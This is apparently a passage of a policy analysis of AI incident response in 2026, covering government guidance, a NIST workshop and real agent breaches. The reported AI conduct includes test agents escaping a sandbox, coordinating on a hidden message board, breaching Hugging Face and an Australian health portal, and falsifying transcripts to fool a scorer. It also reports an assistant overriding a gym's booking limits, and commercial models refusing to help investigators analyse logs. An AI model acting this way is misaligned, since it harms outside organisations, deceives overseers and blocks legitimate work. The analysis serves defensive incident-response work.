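British officials were already referring to loss of control as a separate problem before the joint guidance came out. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the government coordinates preparation for such scenarios. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied on 5 March that many experts take the possibility seriously and mentioned the AI Security Institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026). In May the NCSC advised organisations to make sure their response plans cover agentic AI "failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This wording is broader than the joint guidance's "agent compromise" because a failure or loss of control can happen without an attacker.

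The NCSC gave more specific advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens" and warned against relying on detection after the fact, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026). On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice on isolated test environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance was still in development and would replace it. The advice also asks organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so that they can quickly "pull the plug", and to be able to trace each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown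 safeguard*.

Australian agencies have given similar guidance. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and mechanisms to interrupt or halt AI agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that staff can stop an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state.

The Australian Signals Directorate soon had a small public case where it could apply the joint guidance. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice that treats the case as an example of goal misalignment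 and specification gaming. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. It advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly.

This advice may prevent a repeat, but the notice has no steps for a gym that has just discovered the changes. The gym has to find out which bookings the assistant altered, give the other customer back their place and stop further changes. Rollback would restore an earlier version of the assistant but not the waiting list. The gym can't use the emergency shutdown either, because the assistant belongs to a customer. The gym can block that customer's account if its logs show which account the assistant used.

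## The NIST workshop of May 2026 on AI incident management

The official notice gave the Australian gym no steps for repairing damage that no attacker had caused. Three months earlier, NIST had started work on guidance for such cases as well as for attacks. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incident management at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, as part of its work under the AI Action Plan. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society took part, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The article summarises NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November.

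Besides that report, the public record of the workshop consists mainly of slides and talk abstracts. The three speakers on attacks came from Zenity, CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services, which all sell security products or services. They described problems from their work but gave few figures, so the remedies they proposed are advice based on experience.

### What part the AI plays

Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened the workshop for NIST with *AI Incident Management*, which sorts incidents into two categories. The first is attacks on AI, for which they adopted the definition in CISA's playbook. Their examples include data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. The second is misuse or malfunction, in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This includes a criminal using a model for help with a weapon, and specification gaming.

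Under the two definitions, an attack counts as an incident as soon as it "imminently jeopardizes" a system, while a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. When the agent switches off security updates to keep servers running, the company arguably has no incident until somebody exploits the missing updates, although the same act by an intruder would be an incident at once. Raunak and Cihon presented these as working definitions, and NIST could fix the mismatch by counting potential harm in both.

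Nelson, a co-author of NIST's current incident response guidance, divided the subject by the role that AI plays in an event:

- **Victim or target.** Somebody attacks the AI system.
- **Deceiver.** For an attacker, AI writes more convincing phishing messages. For a defender, it runs a honeypot, a decoy system that lures intruders.
- **Force multiplier.** For an attacker, AI carries out a whole campaign by itself. For a defender, it helps to detect intrusions.

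Of the three roles, only AI as the victim or target fits the definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. Nelson asked what guidance, if any, incident teams need when only the attacker uses AI. In all three roles, AI is either under attack or acting on someone's behalf. The agent that disables updates is doing neither, so it fits only Raunak and Cihon's second category.

Misuse is harder to classify than either scheme suggests. Sean McGregor runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts reports from anyone and had collected 6,173 of them in eight years. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) argues that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails. If a provider forbids its chatbot to write malware and a user gets it to do so anyway, the user has defeated a security control, whereas a user who makes the same request to a model without such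 rules has not.

McGregor also explained why companies share some kinds of incident more readily than others. Security is technically hard, but the commercial side is simple because companies gain by working together on it. A record of accidents helps a company improve its product, but anyone who sues over the product can also use it as evidence. CISA's playbook depends on voluntary reports, so the same approach would probably bring in even fewer reports of malfunctions than of attacks. As a partial answer, McGregor said that governments use a great deal of AI themselves and so have their own reasons to record its failures. A federal agency could log failures in the AI tools it buys without waiting for vendors to report them.

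### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, complained at the workshop that people use three terms interchangeably and then build arrangements that don't suit their purpose. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
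|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn together and prevent incidents | Keep an authority informed | Contain the incident and repair the damage |
| Timing | Continuous | Afterwards, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Among all parties |
| Who | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

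Despite its name, CISA's AI playbook belongs mainly in the first column. The pending federal 72-hour reporting rule belongs in the second, and the Coalition for Secure AI's framework in the third.

The Forum warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. For example, the hospital with the tampered X-ray tool could file a perfect report within 72 hours while its staff still argued over who may switch the tool off. The Forum also warned against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It has an interest in the deadlines, since AI companies would have to meet them. Its point about analysis is fair, but a short first notice followed by a fuller account would address it without delaying the warning.

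The Forum's own sharing arrangement covers vulnerabilities, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. None of these categories clearly covers an agent that did the wrong thing in ordinary use, which is consistent with McGregor's account of what companies are willing to share.

### How much of the old cycle survives

The speakers largely agreed that organisations should keep the familiar phases of incident response. Robert Saul, who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, said that AI incidents call for the same planning cycle, applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity thought that the cycle still applies but has one "crack" in each phase, which AI agents widen until current plans stop working. Both views come from abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. Japan's AI Safety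 Institute also presented its method as a layer on top of NIST's guidance. NIST's November report, however, warned that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete".

In a hypothetical case that helps to test these views, a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its stores full. The agent reads stock levels, emails suppliers, places orders and records them in the accounts. A clerk notices that it has ordered a year's supply of gloves from a company nobody knows. Somebody may have hidden an instruction in a supplier's email, or the agent may have had a target of no shortages and found that over-ordering was the surest way to meet it.

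### Detection

The hospital's usual monitoring would probably miss this, because its network tools would show an approved program connecting to an ordinary website and its login monitoring would show a valid account. The evidence is in the emails the agent read, the text it generated and the actions it took. Workshop participants likewise said that prompt injection, changes in model behaviour and unauthorised actions can escape tools that monitor networks, devices and accounts.

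The proposed remedy is to record more. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), published on the site of Lambros's consultancy, lists four kinds of record, taken from the Coalition for Secure AI: prompts, the model's activity as it produces answers, the agent's use of tools, and changes to its memory. Saul's *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) adds model version history, access to training data and drift measurements. He advises teams to write a reference card that links each question an investigator might ask to the log that holds the answer, and then to practise retrieving the evidence.

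There is a strong case for keeping such records, because nobody can recover a prompt that was never stored. Somebody still has to know what normal behaviour looks like and notice a departure from it, and the best detector may for some time remain a person such as the clerk who knows how many gloves the hospital uses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* reports that an earlier NIST study of deployed AI systems found that logs were scattered across different systems, gradual deterioration was hard to detect and monitoring tools had no widely accepted standards.

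Workshop participants prioritized "reasoning-layer telemetry", a record of what goes on inside the AI system as it works through a task. This would help the hospital find the hidden instruction, if there was one. But the agent itself may have written much of that record, and joint guidance from CISA and its allies advises checking such text against independent logs, which the accounts system and the supplier's website would have in this case. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga also recommends relying on independent logs, particularly where an outside vendor hosts the agent and holds its internal record.

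Participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A hospital agent's logs, for example, may well contain patients' names, and a large store of such logs would be a target for thieves.

### Containment

In an ordinary intrusion, staff disconnect the infected computer. Disconnecting one machine may do little to stop the purchasing agent, which holds separate credentials for the email system, the supplier's website and the accounts. If the agent runs partly on a vendor's servers, or has started other agents to help it, the orders may continue.

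Lambros therefore proposed that teams contain an agent according to its permissions instead of its place in the network. The hospital would cut off the agent's spending everywhere at once but might still let it read stock levels. This requires a list of the agent's credentials, which many organisations don't have. According to Saul, AI systems create service accounts, access keys and other "non-human identities" that never appear in the inventories incident teams use. He recommended an inventory that links each identity to the work it supports, a named person who owns it and a tested procedure for revoking it.

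Companies had told NIST much the same in written submissions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among those that want agents to have their own verifiable identities, narrow permissions and credentials that a system can revoke at machine speed. Okta sells identity management, so it has a commercial interest in this proposal. The submissions contain a stronger argument for fixed controls outside the model, citing attacks that got past defences against prompt injection more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one control of this kind, such as a spending limit in the accounts system, which works whether the agent has followed a planted instruction or misread its target.

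Revoking credentials is standard practice and the best supported of the workshop's remedies, but it can be slow, as CISA found when it replaced its own leaked keys. It also works only on known credentials, and an agent that can create accounts may hold others.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Saul warned that customers who improvise may cause more damage than the attacker did, for example by stopping an agent halfway through a task and corrupting the records that depend on it. If the hospital stops its agent between placing an order and entering it in the accounts, staff may order the same medicine again or never learn that it is coming. Saul proposed agreeing beforehand on a decision tree for each AI component that sets out the options, what the business would lose with each, and who has the authority to accept that loss.

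In *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026) presented the Japan AI Safety Institute's approach, which rests on two qualities that an organisation can evaluate. Observability means that staff can quickly find which component has gone wrong. Controllability means that they can isolate that component alone and let people take over its work. The institute connects the two in its underlying document, reasoning that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to. RockCyber advises organisations to authorise in advance a range of steps short of shutdown, such as restricting certain users, limiting how often they can use a model, or removing one of its capabilities.

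It is still unsettled how much of this should be automated. Workshop participants feared that automated attacks and agent failures would move too fast for human responders. RockCyber cites research finding that a fully automatic response would need to be about 99% confident to avoid disabling important systems by mistake, and it wants a person to decide on containment. The choice probably depends on the step. Software can safely freeze the purchasing agent's spending for an hour, because a mistaken freeze does little harm and staff can reverse it. A person should decide whether to shut down the X-ray tool, since patients are waiting for results.

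### Forensics

Investigators of ordinary software can often reproduce a failure by repeating the steps that led to it. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so the same input can produce a different answer. If the hospital gives the agent the same emails the next day, the agent may place a sensible order.

Lambros recommends capturing a "reproducibility envelope" before any incident, meaning everything someone would need to recreate the situation. RockCyber's list of evidence includes the prompt, the model version and settings, the documents retrieved, the record of tool calls and the contents of memory. The next request overwrites some of these, so a team that starts saving them only after the clerk raises the alarm may be too late.

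Even with a complete envelope, the failure may not recur in a rerun. If the agent over-orders in 3% of runs under identical conditions, the chance of seeing it happen at least once is only about one in four with ten reruns, but 95% with a hundred. Investigators can therefore conclude almost nothing from one clean rerun and should expect to measure how often the failure occurs. The hospital may not be able to investigate this way alone. If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor has much of the evidence and may have replaced the version in the meantime. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to keep evidence.

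Reproducing a failure does not explain it either. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) explains why causes are hard to establish. A system's behaviour depends closely on where an organisation uses it and with what data, a fault can enter at many points from data updates to retraining, and observers can't easily infer the cause from the behaviour. The hospital might reproduce the glove order in 3% of runs and still not know whether the fault came from the wording of the target, the last model update or the data on past orders.

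### Recovery

An ordinary recovery ends when staff have patched the flaw and restored clean copies. If the fault lies in training, a recent backup contains it too, as with the poisoned spam filter in the Reston exercise. Saul pointed out that the people who know a model's history are machine learning engineers and data scientists, who may never have taken part in an incident response, so he wanted them in tabletop exercises. Including them would take little effort, and the organisers of the French exercise of 2025 had already brought such specialists together with incident responders.

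Lambros added that recovery must produce "governance evidence" as well as a repaired system. For the hospital, this could be a record of what changed, which tests the new version passed and who approved its return. Such a record makes somebody responsible for the decision, but it is only as reliable as the tests, and good tests are hard to design. Saul's slides list rolling back a model as an option, with the caveat that this can break other services that rely on it. They don't include a way to decide whether a retrained model is sound.

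Nimura, of the Japanese institute, proposed that organisations recreate real incidents in the environment where the system operates and check whether it can detect, analyse, contain and recover from them. This is a harder test than a discussion and would show whether the same failure would happen again. It would not reveal a backdoor with an undiscovered trigger, such as the symbol in the French airport scenario. The institute's document also doesn't specify how to evaluate the readiness of the organisation rather than the system, which is what tabletop exercises are most useful for.

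Recovery is hardest when nobody attacked the system. After a poisoning attack, the hospital may be able to restore a version from before the attack. But if the purchasing agent over-orders because of how its developer trained it to pursue targets, earlier versions probably have the same problem. The hospital can reword the target or lower the spending limit, but only the developer can change the training. The workshop's remedies have less support for recovery than for the other three phases.

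Turri looked to other industries for ways to learn from such cases. Aviation systematically collects and investigates incident reports and lets people report anonymously. She suggested a mandatory federal repository for AI incidents, with an anonymous channel so that engineers could describe failures without fearing for their jobs. Her proposal would reduce the incentive problem McGregor described, but it would need a law. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

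### In-Q-Tel's exercise and its count of incidents

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, has designed a tabletop exercise about AI failure. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, described it as a 60-minute role-play in which players make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In the scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a tool that detects deepfakes. Officials are using the tool to judge whether a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences is genuine.

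The scenario has no intruder, so the players cannot follow the usual routine of tracing and shutting out an attacker. They have to decide whether to keep using a tool that still runs as its makers built it, whom to tell, and what to do about judgements already based on it. Nobody in Reston had to answer these questions. The scenario covers only part of the problem, though, because people act on a deepfake detector's output, and the players do not have to stop an agent that is taking its own actions. The exercise also lasts only an hour, a quarter of the time available in Reston, and Brennen's slides contain no results from the sessions, so it is more useful as a model for others than as evidence of readiness.

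In-Q-Tel's interest in such failures dates to 2021, when it and the law firm BNH.AI examined 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988. They found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. By that count, CISA's definition would leave out nearly all of the incidents.

The count probably understates attacks, because a biased hiring tool or a crashed car makes the news, while a company that discovers a stolen model or a poisoned dataset may tell nobody. It also predates the widespread use of chatbots and agents, which gave attackers new openings, and it doesn't weigh incidents by the harm they caused. But even if attacks were several times as common as the count suggests, most known incidents would still have had no attacker, which is a good reason to prepare for both kinds of incident.

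Brennen's most practical suggestion was that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, because it can take weeks to understand why a system failed. The plan would set out what to do with the system during those weeks. For the hospital's X-ray tool, one page might be enough. She also listed nine topics for an organisation's policy on AI incidents, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, how to keep track of evidence, and when to keep watching a faulty system instead of stopping it. The last topic matters for agents, because watching for another hour may reveal the cause but also allow more damage.

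### NIST's plans

NIST's November report, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, set out six areas of further work. SI stands for super intelligence, the term a 2026 executive order told agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence. The main area of work is a revision of Special Publication 800-61, NIST's standard guidance on incident response. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. These parts correspond to the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May.

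Two parts would make sense. Attacks have an established profession, a legal definition and reporting channels, so NIST could finish Part A without waiting for agreement on the rest. Malfunctions involve other people, such as the hospital's patient-safety staff, and the readers of 800-61 are mostly security teams, who may not see dealing with a biased or inaccurate tool as their job.

A team often doesn't know at the start which part applies. Players in the French exercise said that staff may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction, and the glove order could be either. The hospital would start the same way in both cases, by freezing the spending, saving the evidence and checking the other orders. NIST could put those steps in a common opening section and separate attacks from malfunctions only once investigators have a likely cause. Otherwise, staff may spend the first hours arguing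 over which document to open. NIST might also publish Part A but not the "possible" Part B, which would leave the more common kind of incident without guidance.

The other five areas support the revision. NIST plans a community of interest where organisations would exchange lessons, and a group in its AI consortium, Task Group 8, on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of Task Group 8 had already commented on the voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents that three agencies published in October. The remaining areas are monitoring and logging, information sharing, and the tracing and observation of AI systems. The logging work could lead NIST to update its log-management guide, Special Publication 800-92, to cover AI-specific evidence, which would help with detection and forensics.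 MeriTalk notes that the road map has no deadlines for any of this.

Workshop participants also asked for tabletop exercises on agent failures, and NIST mentions exercises as one way for the community of interest to find the most urgent gaps. The glove order would suit such an exercise. The facilitator could withhold the cause until the last module, let the players choose between Part A and Part B, and then reveal that they had chosen wrongly. If they had to undo much of their work, NIST would learn, before publishing either part, that the two need a common beginning.

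## The 2026 incidents caused by AI agents, measured against the playbook

The hospital's glove order was hypothetical, but two months after NIST's workshop, two companies had to respond to a real incident at the same time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, without being told to. Both companies published detailed accounts, so the checklist from CISA's AI playbook can be filled in for each side to see which headings still work.

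### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where they could install software through an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

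| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After the package server fails, responders find that someone has taken it over; they rebuild it, and tests resume |
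| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert points OpenAI to unusual activity in its test systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
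| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a conventional response in which the company closed the flaws, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff also wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first refused, an obstacle that few response plans would have foreseen. The models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators analysing an attack from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident. An exercise planner could test this with an inject in which the company's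 usual AI service refuses to read the logs.

The two companies made the connection almost by chance. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI learned it was the source of the attack because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from the same set during its own response. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified. The dates in the two companies' own accounts are consistent with that.

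OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents earlier, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision of 27 June is the most instructive for playbook writers. The monitoring worked, and the responders traced the alert to the right test and found the message board. No outsider had attacked anything at that point, and they let the test run.

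OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours must be escalated and who may pause a system, isolate it, warn affected parties or approve its return. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. CISA's playbook left these rules to each organisation. OpenAI also estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

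The outside investigation did not check OpenAI's account of its response. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that some 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and there was too much material for the researchers to read it all themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, so the public account of how the company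 responded comes largely from OpenAI.

### The checklist, filled in twice

The playbook's longer checklist has nine headings. In the table, Hugging Face's answers come from its 16 July disclosure, when it did not know the source, and OpenAI's come from the 26 August reports.

| Heading | Hugging Face, as victim | OpenAI, as developer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Confirmed intrusion, known first-hand | Confirmed; its own agents left a test and entered another company's systems |
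| First detection | Automated triage of security alerts, itself using AI; entry through a malicious dataset | Alert on 19 July, with earlier ones on 27 June and 5 July |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Two flaws in the processing of datasets | Unknown flaws in the package server; one credential shared by many agents |
| Affected AI artefacts and systems | Internal datasets and servers; no sign of tampering with public models | Package server and research systems; two models, as the cause |
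| Affected users or victims | Assessment of partners and customers still under way | Hugging Face, a user of an unnamed service, a customer of the cloud provider Modal |
| Broader impacts | Intruder moved through several internal clusters; published software clean | No effect on OpenAI's customer data; four private Hugging Face code repositories copied |
| Mitigations | Flaws closed, machines rebuilt, credentials replaced | Test stopped, accounts removed, research model withdrawn |
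| Attribution and malicious actor profile | An autonomous agent system; model and operator unknown | Its own agents; no malicious actor known |
| Technical data and analysis | Log of the intruder's actions | Transcripts, messages and the agents' written reasoning |

The form works well for the victim. Hugging Face could have filled in every section within days, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer to the question of who did it. The sections on detection, vulnerabilities and mitigation work for both companies. A reader with only the two completed forms would see that the same credentials and outside storage account appeared in both.

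The heading on affected AI systems covers the model, its developer and its configuration. Those details are all relevant here, but the heading is meant for systems that an attacker has harmed. If OpenAI entered the research model's name there, an analyst at CISA might conclude that someone had tampered with the model. None of the nine headings covers whether the reporter's own system caused the incident. Adding that question at the top of the form would prevent the misreading.

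"Attribution and malicious actor profile" is the longest heading, and it fails in a different way for each company. Hugging Face could describe the intruder's methods and tools, but it wrongly supposed that someone was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The mistake did not harm Hugging Face's containment, since closing a flaw works against any intruder. But OpenAI kept launching agents until 20 July, and a victim looking for a criminal is less likely to call a respected AI company and ask it to check its tests.

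OpenAI can name the intruder at once, which makes most of the heading unnecessary. It is unclear whether the identity is the company, the research model or the 700 separate agents. Some entries also produce misleading answers. One entry covers efforts to erase traces, and METR found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified steps, all on a small scale. On the form, this looks like an attempt to hide the intrusion. According to METR, the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their results.

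The reason for the attack is also hard to classify, because "malicious" is the wrong word and "accidental" understates what happened. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) compares the agents to students looking for answers that others had already shared. METR partly disagrees, concluding that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR also quotes agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

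METR has proposed questions that suit the developer better. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should ask which models, conditions and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so most of the answers cannot go into a first report, but it could include the models, conditions and safeguards, because the developer knows those on the first day.

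### Testing for lawful authority

The checklist applies only to events within the playbook's definition, which covers events that jeopardise AI systems and related systems "without lawful authority". Applying that phrase gives a different result for each party.

The Hugging Face breach meets the part of the playbook's definition that requires a lack of authority. The company never permitted the access, and a password that a user carelessly published does not amount to its permission. The definition applies regardless of whether the intruder was human or meant harm, so it fits an agent with no malicious operator better than the checklist does. The breach is harder to fit to the other half of the definition, which concerns AI as the target. Here AI was the intruder, and the agents broke into servers that process datasets, which are fairly ordinary web infrastructure even at an AI company. A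 broad reading would still include the breach because Hugging Face's platform exists to serve AI models, while a strict reading would treat it as a normal cyber incident under NIST's definition.

Whether OpenAI's case meets the definition depends on the date. In May, agents left notes for one another on the package server using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them. They used access they already had and exploited no flaw, so the event falls outside the definition, although the practice grew into the channel that hundreds of agents later used to coordinate. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to make themselves administrators of the server. Nobody at OpenAI had approved that, which suggests they lacked authority. But OpenAI had set these agents to work finding and exploiting flaws on machines it controlled, and it is odd to say that a company's software trespassed on the company's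 own server. Lawyers could argue either side. From 11 July there is little room for dispute, because the agents were accessing systems that belonged to someone else, and OpenAI could not authorise that.

Human security testers avoid this ambiguity with a contract that lists the systems they may attack, and a tester who attacks any other system has exceeded their authority. A developer could write a similar list for each test of an AI agent. Staff could then treat the agent's first action on an unlisted system as an incident, whoever owned that system, although the list would not restrain the agent. Government agencies will also have to decide when a test becomes an incident. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, said that a similar federal incident could begin with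 authorised security testing.

The other victims are more straightforward. The agents used one outsider's account on an unnamed service to store attack files and stolen credentials. They also took over a Modal customer's application. It required no login, but that did not give the agents permission to take control of it. According to OpenAI's report, Modal's own platform was not compromised.

As written, the definition clearly covers a runaway agent only once it enters somebody else's systems. The developer sees the evidence first but has the least reason to think the playbook applies. It could still report the software flaw, as OpenAI did on 6 July when it told the package server's maker about one. But such a report does not have to mention that the finder's own agents had been using the flaw for more than a week.

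### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the Australian government was not told of another incident involving OpenAI's agents for 84 days. The agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The government was told on 10 September, and OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October.

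A victim in this position can complete nearly the opposite parts of the checklist from Hugging Face. Attribution is the one heading it can complete on the first day, because the developer has supplied the answer. If it did not notice the access itself, it has to reconstruct the first detection, the affected users and the effects from whatever twelve-week-old logs it has kept. There is little doubt about lawful authority, since a company in another country cannot authorise its software to enter a government service.

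The dates do not show when OpenAI realised what had happened, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification. The playbook sets no deadline for either and does not ask the developer to warn the victim directly. It is also unclear whether the pending US reporting rule would help, because it covers incidents that an organisation suffers rather than those its software causes elsewhere. CISA may pass reports on to foreign partners such as the Australian Signals Directorate, so a channel to the Australian government did exist.

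Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Mythos 5 had placed a malicious package on the main public index of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach came at least three months before the public disclosure. The sequence suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted other developers to search their records, and Mario Vuksan's *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) describes it as the case that set off the summer's disclosures.

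The package makes this case similar to the playbook's PyTorch example, in which an attacker uploaded a counterfeit package to the same index, and mostly the same organisations would have to respond. The checklist's technical headings apply unchanged, and the developer can supply the package's exact contents, so analysts don't have to take it apart.

If a test tells an agent to attack a simulated company, and an error in the setup lets it reach a real one, the agent may be following its instructions. The playbook's definition does not distinguish this from a case where the agent ignored a limit, because the three organisations gave no permission in either. A developer's response should differ, because it has to correct the test in both cases but also has to find out why the model ignored a limit in the second. The checklist's heading on vulnerabilities could cover a faulty test setup, but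 the form has no obvious place to record whether the agent was following its instructions.

### No documented part for CISA

No public account of the three cases appears to mention CISA, JCDC or the AI playbook as part of the response. OpenAI names outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the package server. Hugging Face mentions forensic specialists and law enforcement. A July MeriTalk article on Washington's reaction quotes a member of Congress and the head of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, but nobody from CISA.

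Someone may have reported the incident without the report becoming public, because CISA removes names from what it passes on and the 2015 information-sharing law exempts such reports from public records requests. The law was in force that July, so its two lapses cannot explain a missing report. Still, OpenAI described its partners at length and took part in the June 2024 exercise in Reston, whose main reported benefit was that companies learned whom in government to call. If OpenAI used those contacts, it had little reason not to say so.

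Some information was shared through the Cloud Security Alliance, a private non-profit, which compiled a post-mortem with input from Hugging Face and several hundred security chiefs. Help Net Security reported on it twelve days after the first disclosure. The post-mortem quickly gave other companies practical advice, but it did not replace a central recipient of confidential reports, which alone can notice when two organisations are describing the same event.

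Such a match was possible here because Hugging Face's investigators found the internet name of OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI's responders had found on 5 July that somebody had control of that server. If both companies had sent CISA a completed checklist, an analyst could have made the connection by 16 July, four days before the companies did. The breach was over by then, but the match would have stopped OpenAI's tests sooner. On 19 July, agents were still gaining administrator access to OpenAI's cloud systems. But OpenAI would have had to file a report after 5 July about an event that arguably fell outside the definition.

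On 30 November CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which malicious actors used software that automates attacks with language models, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agency urged organisations to exercise their response plans and decide in advance who may contain an attack. This is sound advice for an organisation in Hugging Face's position, but it assumes that someone is directing the AI agents.

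### An ordinary intrusion or a different kind of event

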